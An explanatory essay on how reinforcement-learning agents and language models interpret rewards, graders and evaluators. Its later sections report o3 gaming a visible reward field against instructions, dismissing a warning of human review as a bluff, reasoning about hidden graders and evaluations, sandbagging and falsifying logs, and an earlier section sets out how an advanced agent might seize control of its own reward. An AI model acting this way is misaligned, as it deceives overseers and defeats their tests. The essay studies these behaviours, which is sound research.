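It would be hard to tell the two agents apart by watching them. Both would predict the penalty correctly, and both would avoid unnecessary trips through cell 2. They might also behave alike in the new building, because an agent that had practised on hundreds of tasks with penalties near glass could learn to keep away from glass without knowing that anyone wanted it to. To show that an agent reasons about its designer, an experimenter would need a case where the agent could predict something from the designer's reasons but not from past correlations.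 Language models at least have the necessary concepts, because they learn from text in which people explain their rules.

### Rewards as messages

The designers above expect the agent to maximise whatever rewards they choose, but people who give rewards by hand often seem to expect something else. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in 2019 in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

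Their example is a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step he takes in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, he will soon learn the route. If he just wants biscuits, he will walk up and down the path all day and never go inside.

Ho and colleagues used such loops to find out whether people who teach with rewards expect the learner to maximise them or to read them as messages. Only a teacher who expects the learner to maximise rewards needs to make sure that it can't gain a net reward by repeating a loop.

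In the first experiment, online participants trained 24 virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants analyzed, 36 created at least one loop that a dog could repeat for a net reward, even by their own judgments of which shocks and treats a dog would accept. One six-step loop through the garden and back yielded an average of 1.20, where a treat is worth 1 and a shock −1.

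The results were much the same when Ho and colleagues replaced the scale with one of only physical rewards and punishments, or one of only praise and scolding. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the praise-and-scolding scale.

In later experiments, people taught a single learner over several simulated days, and some of these learners responded to the feedback. Learners that treated the feedback as messages learned the whole task. Those that maximised their rewards generally learned to stay on the path, but people struggled to get them into the house. In the main version of the experiment, participants couldn't teach the full task to any of the four reward-maximising algorithms. The algorithms were capable of learning it, since a simulated teacher succeeded by rewarding them only for reaching the house. Real participants kept rewarding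 the intermediate steps, even when the dog was obviously exploiting this.

Repeated success weakened the pattern. In one experiment, the dog's behaviour improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the participants did. After seven perfect days, the participants' average reward for the six-step loop was 0.19, not significantly different from zero. They still rewarded correct steps, but gave smaller rewards.

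A learner that treats feedback as messages works backwards from the feedback to the behaviour the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues write this as

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*),

where π* is the policy the teacher has in mind, h is the history so far, and f_i is the teacher's response to action a_i in state s_i. Π means that the learner multiplies together the probabilities of all the responses. The learner then does what it thinks the teacher wants, whether or not this brings the most biscuits.

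Suppose somebody teaches the corridor this way, by hand, giving 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. An agent that maximises its total over 20 steps will take 12 to the right and 8 to the left, reaching the end on the last step with 12 − 4 = 8. Walking straight to the end would earn only 4. The agent has read every reward correctly but missed what the teacher wanted. It could also misread the teacher's growing satisfaction. Participants gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, and a payoff maximiser would take this to mean that the world was getting worse.

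An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake. The corridor's original designer wrote her rewards for a maximiser, and in cell 1 her rule gives −0.1 for moving in either direction. An agent that took negative rewards to mean "wrong" would conclude that it shouldn't go either way.

People differ in what they mean by rewards and punishments. In the first experiment, 15 participants used them to mark each action as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping on any permitted tile, even if it was going in the wrong direction. A learner that expected the first kind of teacher would misinterpret rewards from the second.

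People who are punished also look for a message in the punishment. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. The results apply best to agents that get their rewards directly from people, for example through a feedback button, because the participants in these studies weren't engineers writing reward functions.

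### Could the reward itself be the goal?

All these interpretations assume that a reward is about something other than itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation could prove this to an agent. If people send it a large reward because something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward.

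They illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesize that its goal is a high number on the box, or that its goal is a high number in front of the camera. Both hypotheses fit its whole history as long as nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

The agent could test these hypotheses by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it to the camera while the box shows 0.3. It would receive a reward of 1, which only the camera hypothesis predicts. Other such tests would also favor the camera hypothesis, because every reward the agent observes has come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to take over the delivery of its own rewards. In an article for The Decoder, they add that the agent would never be finished,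 because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or meddling humans.

The ambiguity alone doesn't lead to this conclusion. The argument also needs several assumptions about the agent:

- It can think of hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person can, including the one about the camera.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the knowledge is worth the cost.
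- It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- It has so many possible actions that some of them would probably let it interfere with its rewards.
- It can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it, if that is possible at all.

The agent in the corridor fails most of these. It can only move left and right, so it cannot reach the program that computes its rewards. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* makes the same point about simple systems with restricted actions, but warns that internet access could give an advanced system many complex actions.

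One reply is to reject the assumption about initial bias. Someone who knows why people build reward systems would think it very unlikely that the designer's only goal was to put a 1 in front of a camera. Shaping raises a similar problem, because the agent can't tell from its rewards alone how the rule divides into parts, but it can if it also makes a reasonable assumption about designers.

Inverse reward design gives an agent this kind of bias. The agent's goal is the true reward, and the proxy is only evidence of it. A number the agent wrote itself is no evidence of what Alice wants, so the agent gains nothing by forging one. But someone has to build or train this assumption into the agent, and the agent has to recognise its own forgeries.

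Cohen and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning as a possible remedy, along with imitating people, planning only for the near future, avoiding risk, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better options instead of choosing the best. They have concerns about all of these remedies. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen has asked whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

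Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes a more basic premise, that a trained agent will want reward. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose the essay's trash-collecting robot gets its rewards when a person presses a button. Later working out exactly what the button does wouldn't give the robot a reason to press it. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, so it would put away less trash, which is a bad result by its current standards.

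Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like it. A note later added to Turner's essay limits it to algorithms that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the world. So the two works are partly about different agents. Cohen and colleagues' agent infers its goal from the rewards it observes and then plans to achieve it, whereas Turner's has whatever goals its past rewards built into its weights.

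Reward-reading agents can have features of both. The kind of algorithm Turner discusses can train an agent like RL², but the agent receives rewards as input from the first step, and training strengthens the computations that use them. Turner's argument relies partly on the idea that thoughts about reward play no role early in training, when the agent's habits are forming. That idea is less convincing if the agent can't do its task without processing rewards.

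But an agent can use rewards without wanting them. When RL² returns to an arm that just gave a reward, it may be treating that reward as information about the arm. In a bandit problem, choosing the best arm is also how the agent gets the highest numbers, so training can't show which of the two it is after. This is the same ambiguity Cohen and colleagues describe, except that here the researchers studying the agent face it.

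Selection may also favour reward optimizers. If training sometimes rewards something other than completing the task, a policy that predicts what will be rewarded should earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task. Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always goes with it, such as reaching the goal. This holds as long as the two always go together, but they don't when the reward rules contain mistakes.

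Turner also says that starting from a pretrained language model would matter in ways the essay doesn't analyse. The robot with the button begins training with no concept of reward, whereas a language model may have learned from thousands of descriptions of rewards, and of the people who design them, before it receives its first one.

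## Do trained agents use the reward values they are given?

An agent can use its rewards to act better without representing the rule behind them. Suppose two slot machines pay out 90% and 10% of the time, and an agent stays after a win and switches after a loss. It will spend 90% of its time on the better machine and win 82% of its pulls, compared with 50% for an agent that picks at random. Yet it remembers only its last pull and doesn't represent either payout rate.

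Experiments differ in how much they can show about whether trained agents use their reward values. If performance falls when researchers remove the rewards, the agent needs them. If behaviour changes when researchers falsify the rewards, the agent responds to the values and not just to having more data in its input. But an agent could pass both tests without knowing the reward rule. Researchers can show that it knows the rule only if it predicts rewards it hasn't received yet, or if they find the rule's quantities, such as the size of a penalty, in the network's internal activity.

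### What each training target favours

Training pushes a network to keep information that reduces its loss, so the training target gives some indication of which parts of a reward rule the network will keep. The predictions below assume perfectly trained networks, and real ones may behave differently.

A decision-pretrained transformer learns to output the optimal action. Potential-based shaping doesn't change that action, so the network isn't trained to work out the potentials Φ themselves, though it may still use them to predict the action. Suppose it trains on thousands of corridors with the exit on either the left or the right, and every designer made the potentials rise towards the exit. If the context contains a single step to the right with a reward of 0.1, the network can infer that the exit is on the right, even if no agent has reached it yet. It has then learned something about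 how designers write rewards, but it needs only the sign of the shaping term.

The same target encourages the network to estimate a penalty only as precisely as its choices require. Suppose the corridor had a detour around cell 2 that reduced the reward by 0.1. The optimal action would be to take the detour whether the penalty at cell 2 was 0.2 or 20, so the network would only need to detect that the penalty was more than 0.1. Training on detours that reduced the reward by many different amounts would encourage more precise estimates.

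Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to copy a learner, and shaping does affect how a learner improves. For example, after trying each direction once from cell 2, a learner prefers to go right if its rewards include shaping, but has no preference if they don't. The transformer can predict the next action well in both cases only if it uses those rewards. Later in the history both learners always go right, so the shaping no longer helps predict their actions. If every training history uses the same potentials, the network could also store their effect in its weights and ignore the shaping in its context.

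A network trained to predict rewards has to account for the shaping to be accurate. On the straight walk down the corridor, a network that left it out would predict 0, −0.2, 0 and 1 instead of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Its mean squared error would be 0.03, and including the shaping would reduce this to zero. But the error depends only on the total reward at each step, so the network can predict perfectly without separating the shaping from the rest.

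| Training target | Effect of potential-based shaping on the target | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The optimal action | None | The network uses shaping only as a clue to the best action |
| A learner's next action | Changes it while the learner is still improving | The network tracks shaping early in a history, and less later on |
| The next reward | Adds the shaping term | The network retains the shaping, but only as part of the total |
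| The Q-value of each action | Lowers it by Φ(s) | The network retains Φ, mixed into its estimates |

Researchers could test these predictions by training one transformer to predict rewards and another to output optimal actions, using the same corridors with many different potentials. For each transformer, they could then train a probe, a small model that takes the transformer's internal activity as input, to estimate the potential of a given cell. The probe should do better on the transformer that predicts rewards.

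### Learning a task or recognising it

In 2016, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their meta-learner's input, and its performance on bandit problems fell to chance. The agent therefore depended on its rewards, but it might have used them only to identify which familiar task it was in, and then repeated behaviour stored in its weights.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Laskin and colleagues that counts against this explanation. Laskin and colleagues tested their algorithm-distillation transformer on bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training, and it still improved with experience. An agent that had memorised which arms tend to give high rewards would have kept choosing the wrong ones.

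Song and colleagues conclude that the only plausible explanation is that the network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm on its context. This may be right, but the algorithm could be very simple. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss would also cope with reversed arms. The experiment shows that rewards can override what the network learned in training, but not that the network represents how much reward each arm gives.

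Recognising a task also needn't be a crude shortcut. An agent that knows which tasks are likely to come up can do very well by working out how probable each one is, given its rewards so far, and acting accordingly. Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, does this in three steps:

1. Use the rewards so far to work out how probable each set of payout rates is.
2. Draw one set at random according to those probabilities.
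3. Pull the arm that would be best if that set were the true one.

The chance of pulling an arm then equals the probability that it is the best arm. Lee and colleagues proved that a decision-pretrained transformer would choose arms this way under ideal conditions, including unlimited training data and a flexible enough network.

### Two tests of Bayesian reasoning

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the decision transformer) tested whether real decision-pretrained transformers behave this way. They derived two conditions that any Bayesian posterior sampler, such as Thompson sampling, must meet.

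The first condition is sufficient-statistic invariance. In a simple bandit, the number of times the agent has pulled each arm and the total reward from that arm contain everything relevant to the choice, so two contexts with the same counts and totals should lead to the same action probabilities. Chen and colleagues altered contexts without changing either quantity. They either sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest or replaced individual rewards while keeping each arm's total, for example by changing 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

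The second condition is the martingale property. If a Bayesian reasoner imagines possible future results, its beliefs after those results should on average equal its beliefs now. Somebody who expects to be more confident of rain after tomorrow's forecast should already be more confident today. For a context D_n of n pulls and an imagined continuation of m more, the condition is

E[π(a | D_{n+m})] = π(a | D_n),

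where π(a | D) is the probability that the model picks arm a after context D.

Chen and colleagues tested this condition with two variants of the model that predict rewards as well as actions. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next pull and its reward in histories produced by Thompson sampling.

They ran the tests on three kinds of bandit.

| Bandit | Arms | Reward from an arm | Longest context |
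| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 5 | A fixed average between 0 and 1, plus noise | 500 pulls |
| Bernoulli | 5 | 1 with a fixed probability, otherwise 0 | 500 pulls |
| Linear | 10 | A weighted sum of two known features of the arm, with hidden weights shared by all arms, plus noise | 200 pulls |

The original model failed all 56 tests of the first condition, each using 5,000 random environments. The highest p-value was 0.00023, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if altering the contexts had no effect on average. Both variants also failed every test of the first condition. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two, both on Bernoulli bandits.

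The models still chose well. On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret (the reward it lost by not always pulling the best arm) closely followed that of Thompson sampling, but its action probabilities did not match. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that an agent draws the right conclusions from its rewards.

Sensitivity to order explains only some of the failures. Chen and colleagues built versions of the original model and DPT′ that could not respond to the order of the pulls. These versions passed the sorting test automatically, but they still failed when the individual rewards changed, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

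These results warrant some caution. With 5,000 environments per test, even a small shift in the action probabilities could give a tiny p-value. The replacement rewards also had more spread than the real ones, so the contexts were unlike any the models had been trained on. Finally, order would matter to a Bayesian reasoner who believed the arms might change over time, and Chen and colleagues note that the first test assumes a model without such beliefs.

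The martingale results for DPT′ have a more serious problem. DPT′ learned to predict only the best arm's rewards, so when it simulates a pull, it generates the reward the arm would give if it were the best, which is too high on average. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward half the time, and the other's reward rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so each has a 50% chance of being the best. Even a perfect reasoner that simulated one pull this way and treated it as real would, on average, raise its probability that the uncertain arm is best to about 56%. GDPT learned to predict ordinary pulls, so its failures are better evidence that these networks don't reason as a Bayesian would.

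In the replacement test, the original model's choices depended on how an arm's rewards were spread around their average, although its training gave it no reason to use this information. So it could also respond to shaping potentials that don't change the best action. Chen and colleagues' bandits had no shaping terms or penalties, so their experiments don't test this directly.

Falck, Wang and Holmes, whose 2024 work inspired the martingale test, had earlier found similar violations in language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. But those models were learning from ordinary examples in their prompts rather than from rewards.

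### Giving the network a belief about rewards

If a network doesn't form accurate beliefs from raw rewards, its designers can give it a belief as an input. Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa (2026), in *Heuristic Transformer*, first trained an encoder to compress past transitions into a few numbers that represent a probability distribution over possible rewards. They then trained a transformer to output optimal actions given the past transitions, this belief, and the current state. After training, new experience updates the belief but doesn't change any weights.

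The Heuristic Transformer adapted faster than a decision-pretrained transformer when searching for a hidden goal in Dark Room, and its advantage was larger in a bigger version of the task. It was also better at navigating a 3D world from camera images. The results on simulated robots were less clear. On a two-legged walker, the Heuristic Transformer scored 3,565 and the decision-pretrained transformer scored 3,099, each with a margin of 433. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 1,968 and 1,879, each with a margin of 61.

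These gains suggest that the ordinary model misses some useful information in its rewards. But the Heuristic Transformer also has an extra network and an extra stage of training, either of which might help for other reasons. The encoder learns about rewards rather than optimal actions, so the earlier predictions imply that its belief would include any shaping. Dippel and colleagues tested the whole system's performance but didn't test what the belief contained.

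### Reward in the weights of a transformer

Other researchers have worked out which weights would make a transformer run a known learning algorithm. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the total reward the learner currently expects from state s. If a step turns out better than expected, δ is positive and the learner raises its estimate for s.

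In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) derived weights that let a one-layer transformer perform the updates of SARSA, an algorithm that uses this kind of error to estimate the value of actions. They also trained a transformer to copy SARSA's updates on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. The important weights converged to the predicted pattern, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale. On 100 new tasks, the transformer improved its policy about as well as SARSA did.

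This network uses the size of each reward, because its weights add the reward directly into the error. Shaping lowers the values in each state by that state's potential, so the network's estimates would also contain the potentials, mixed with the values of the task itself.

Liang and Lai made the computation much easier for their transformer to learn. Its input included the current estimates and the features of the next state already multiplied by γ, and its training target was the exact update it had to perform. The transformer also used a simplified form of attention. With a single head of softmax attention, the type of attention most language models use, it didn't match SARSA as well. So their experiment shows that a transformer can learn this computation, but not that other reward-reading agents have learned it.

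*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of proof to networks that write down intermediate results before they answer. With the right weights, each intermediate result is equivalent to one more temporal-difference update on the same experience. The error shrinks with every step, so an agent in this setting can learn more from the same rewards by reasoning for longer, until the error reaches a floor that depends on how much experience is in the context.

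Xie and colleagues also proved that these weights minimise a training loss that doesn't involve copying another learner's updates. This makes it more plausible that such computations could arise without anyone intending them. The proofs cover only networks that use the same simplified attention and estimate how well a fixed policy will do.

### Telling language models whether they were right

Researchers can run these tests on a language model just by editing its prompt. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) asked models to classify short requests, such as questions to a bank. One dataset, Banking77, has 77 possible labels, and the models didn't receive a list of them. After each answer, the software added to the model's context the question, the answer and a sentence saying whether the answer was right.

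One method kept the full history in the context. Another picked about a tenth of the earlier answers at random for each new question, which made the model's guesses more varied. When the second method included only correct answers in the context, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77.

But this result doesn't show that the model read its feedback. The software had already used the feedback to remove the wrong answers, so the model could improve just by imitating the answers that were left. Other versions of the experiment test the model's own use of feedback. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with the random method on Banking77 and on CLINC150, which has 150 labels.

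| Earlier answers in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All answers, with accurate feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All answers, with 10% of the feedback reversed | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All answers, with all the feedback reversed | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| All answers, with no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
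| Wrong answers only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Accurate feedback raised final accuracy by 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150 compared with no feedback, so the model used it. With reversed feedback, the model scored slightly lower than with none on Banking77 and six points higher on CLINC150, though with 500 test questions even the larger difference could be due to chance. If the model had fully believed the reversed feedback, it should have done much worse than with none, because its wrong answers were praised.

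The model seems to have partly copied the answers in its context regardless of the feedback, which would explain why it did so much better when the software removed the wrong ones. With the full history, it improved only from 15.6% to 18.4% on Banking77, even with accurate feedback. Monea and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble learning from their mistakes, at least when they don't reason about them explicitly.

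Monea and colleagues also describe the gains without accurate feedback as negligible. That is fair for the full history, but with the random method Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 17.2% to 30.8% without any feedback. The earlier answers probably helped by showing the model what the labels look like. When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless ones, such as "label" followed by a number, the models didn't improve without feedback. With these meaningless labels and only correct answers in its context, Llama still improved from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150.

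### Giving language models a score

Monea and colleagues expressed rewards in words, partly to avoid the question of whether models can interpret numerical rewards. Song and colleagues studied that question by giving models numbers. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adds the attempt and its score, labeled "Reward", to the next prompt. The model gets no explanation of the score. In the main version, the prompts alternate between asking for something completely different from every earlier attempt and asking for an attempt that will earn more reward.

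One task was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 played the game, and a second copy with a different prompt scored each step. A step earned 3 if it left numbers that could certainly make 24, 1 if they probably could, and 0 if they couldn't.

In an example prompt for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt adds 9 and 10, subtracts 13 to get 6, and then adds 4 to get 10. Its three steps earned 3, 3 and 0. A model that used these rewards correctly would keep the first two steps and change the last to 6 × 4, which gives the target of 24. But the rewards don't distinguish completing the task from guidance toward it, because a last step that reached 24 would earn 3, the same as an earlier step that only kept 24 possible.

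The table compares Song and colleagues' method with three others. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own work and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes comments on its scored attempts and reads those comments before trying again. Best-of-N keeps the best of many independent attempts by the model.

| Task | Model | Rewards in the prompt | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
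| Game of 24, share of problems solved within 50 attempts | GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| ScienceWorld, best return out of 100 | GPT-4.1 mini | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| Guessing the abstract of an unseen paper, overlap with the real one | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

In a creative writing task, GPT-4.1 again scored its own work, from 1 to 10 for coherence. An automated judge preferred the results to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and to Self-Refine's in 86%. The advantage was less consistent in mathematics competitions. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems from one contest, compared with 23% with Reflexion. But in its reasoning mode, it solved 80% of the problems from another contest, compared with 83% with Self-Refine.

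The model's best result can improve simply because it has made many different attempts. Song and colleagues tested this by removing the rewards and asking only for something new each time, and the best results were significantly worse. In another test, they set every reward to 0. They report that performance dropped, as it also did when the prompt included only the last three attempts. However, a reward of 0 in the Game of 24 means that a step was a mistake, so a prompt full of zeros doesn't just remove the reward signal but gives the model false information about its good steps.

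The abstract-writing task is the best evidence that the models learned something from the numbers. GPT-4.1 mini received only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the abstracts. Its reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that its version contained. Over 200 attempts, it kept improving after the other methods had levelled off. However, this measure doesn't penalise extra text, so some of the gain could have come from writing longer abstracts.

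ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments, rewards the player for completing subgoals, and these rewards add up to 100 if the player finishes the task. In an example prompt, the task is to change the state of water. In one attempt, the player earned 3 for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet, and 2 for turning on the kitchen stove, then ran out of steps. In the next attempt, the player repeated the first two moves, tried to turn on the stove while still in the bathroom, and finished with 69.

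An agent could produce this second attempt by repeating actions that had earned reward before. Focusing on the water earned 66 and the stove earned 2, although the task needs heat or cold and focusing on the water doesn't change it. Song and colleagues measured how many points the models earned, which can't show whether a model took the 66 as a sign of what the designers cared about.

They also looked inside Qwen3-32B for signs that it processes rewards. They gave it prompts with five earlier pieces of writing, each assigned a reward of 1 or 10 at random, regardless of quality. They then measured how strongly each attention head they tested attended to each piece, compared with a prompt in which every reward was 1. In 597 of the 2,048 heads, attention correlated significantly with the reward, when chance alone would produce about 102. Of those 597 heads, 249 attended more to pieces with a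 high reward and 348 to pieces with a low one.

Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learns from both successes and failures. Because the rewards were random, the heads must have been responding to the numbers, not the writing. But some heads might respond the same way if the 10 or 1 were labeled as something other than a reward, such as a page number. A test with other labels could check this. With only two reward values, the experiment also can't show whether the heads track the size of a reward or just distinguish one number from another.

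## What do language agents infer about whoever scores them?

A language agent has learned about graders, tests and developers from text before it gets its first score, so it can treat "Reward: −0.1" as somebody's choice. But it may not use this knowledge. *Physics of RL* points out that a model can learn to take highly rewarded actions without ever representing reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training environment. The models that improved at the Game of 24 by reading bare scores may not have considered who set them either.

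### What a test report gives away

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a function that works out the fines on overdue library books. The agent submits 60 lines of code and gets back this invented report:

| Item | Result | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests (weight 0.8) | 9 of 10 passed; failed "no_fine_on_bank_holidays" | 0.72 |
| Readability (weight 0.2) | 5 out of 10 | 0.10 |
| Length penalty (0.002 per line over 40) | 20 lines over | −0.04 |
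| Total | | 0.78 |

An agent like RL² would receive only the 0.78, which countless other combinations of results could produce.

From the name of the failed test, an agent can learn a requirement that the developer may never have mentioned. It can also guess the reason, which is presumably that the library is closed on bank holidays, so nobody can return a book. An agent that works this out might also stop charging fines on Sundays, although none of the tests it knows about covers Sundays. Another agent might cheat by using the name to guess which date the test checks and making the function return zero on that date. Both agents could pass the test, so the score wouldn't show which one had understood the developer.

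The agent can use the weights to compare passing tests with keeping the code short. Passing a test adds 0.08 to the score and 40 extra lines of code subtract the same amount, so the agent can add up to 40 lines to handle bank holidays without lowering its score. But the report doesn't explain why the developer chose these weights. She may have given readability a weight of 0.2 because it matters little, or because it matters a lot and she doesn't trust the model that grades it.

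The length penalty suggests that somebody expected the code to be too long. Perhaps an earlier model padded its answers, or the developer has to maintain the code and wants less of it. The developer probably chose the limit of 40 lines after seeing or writing a solution of about that length.

The report also raises the question of whose wishes a score reflects. The person who asked for the function, the programmer who wrote the tests, and the company that trained the model may all want different things. A model that infers that a score reflects somebody's choice still has to determine how much weight that choice should get.

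### A visible reward for the wrong answer

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, from March 2026, describes one of the simplest conflicts between an instruction and a reward. The prompt asks for an even number, but a field in the same prompt shows a reward for an odd one. The researchers call the rate of odd answers the gaming rate.

Researchers compared three versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Two were checkpoints, or saved copies, from early and late in a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at making the model more capable. The third was the production model, which had also gone through safety training. The wording of the instruction strongly affected the gaming rate, but the late checkpoint had the highest rate under every wording.

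The researchers then renamed the field. When they called it "score" or "grade", the model followed it more often as training went on, as it had with "reward", but it didn't follow the field when they called it "cost" or "loss". A model that acted on any conspicuous detail in its prompt would have followed the field under every name, so this one seems to have responded to what the names mean. It is harder to explain why the model also ignored the field when it was called "evaluation", which the researchers count as a negative name although a high evaluation is normally good.

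The late checkpoint would make an effort to find out what the field rewarded. When the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

The researchers also told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. They made these instructions increasingly emphatic and specific, but by the end of the capabilities training the model still followed the hint some of the time. This makes simple confusion a less likely explanation, because the prompt stated what the researchers wanted.

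Threats didn't stop it either. In one version, the prompt stated what percentage of responses must be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. This had some effect, but the model sometimes gave an odd number even when a check was almost certain. In another version, the prompt warned that if a response broke the instructions, a human would read the reasoning behind it. In one case where the late checkpoint gamed anyway, it wrote: "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review." The model was inferring why somebody had written the warning, and it was wrong, because the researchers did read the reasoning.

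The gaming rate is hard to interpret because the model goes through nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, often several times. The researchers say the rate measures something like the model's bias towards one reading. It doesn't show what the model would do if it were certain that an odd number earned a reward.

In the comments below the post, one reader argued that the environment works as an honesty test. A model with a long-term plan wouldn't give itself away for such a small prize, so a model that takes the prize probably cares only about reward in the current episode. A researcher who had studied the model replied that it had little to lose. It hadn't yet been through safety training, so it had no particular reason to think misbehaviour would have bad consequences for it, and developers were unlikely to begin expensive retraining over one odd number.

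The same researcher said that the model often talked itself into misaligned actions by reasoning that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. If that reasoning is sincere, a model that games the field may be trying to please its developers but be mistaken about what they want. The developers can't tell from an odd number alone whether the model made this mistake or was indifferent to them.

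The environment does show the model a reward, but the field states a rule in advance, whereas RL² and the Game of 24 players read the results of their own earlier actions. The experiment therefore tests how a model responds to an announced reward, not what it would infer from a history of scores.

### Reasoning about graders nobody has mentioned

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it is in. They searched for such reasoning in o3's chain of thought, the text the model writes as it works towards an answer.

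In one scenario, the model gets a coding task that is impossible to complete. The late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch its workaround. In another scenario, the model has to record values that exceed a legal or safety threshold. There it raised the possibility that a language model might score its report for believability, or that a program might search the report for keywords.

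This kind of reasoning became more common during the capabilities training. On alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. On capability evaluations, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both, so the model hadn't just become better at recognizing safety tests.

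Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in the scenario with the falsified records metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya asked the model directly to tell evaluation transcripts from real ones, it hadn't become significantly better at doing so. They suggest that it had become more inclined to think about tests, but not necessarily better at recognising them.

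The rates vary a lot between environments, and they changed in different directions between the late checkpoint and the deployed model, after safety training.

| Environment | What the model faces | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible Coding Task | It can't finish, but could claim that it has | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | A high score on a quiz would block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
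| Log Falsification | Accurate records would bring penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% |

At the same time, misaligned actions in Log Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. In the sandbagging quiz, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

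The quiz also shows that incentives affect how much the model reasons about being evaluated. In a second version, a low score would block deployment, so the model had no reason to underperform. This reasoning increased over training only in the original version, although the model was told in both that it was being evaluated.

More reasoning about the grader didn't always change what the model did. In one scenario, the model is asked for private answers to a survey and then for a copy for a safety review board, which will deny the model upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. Over training, the model considered a wider range of theories about what the scenario rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

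### Wrong about the examiner

The models often seemed to be wrong about who was testing them. The scenarios came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that had worked with OpenAI. Yet across five of them, the model wrote "Redwood" (Redwood Research is another AI safety organisation) more often than "OpenAI". METR, which evaluates AI models, had also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was in an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation.

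These may not all be mistakes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. During training, it also increasingly used the private-sounding terms "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for people or programs that might be judging it from outside the scenario.

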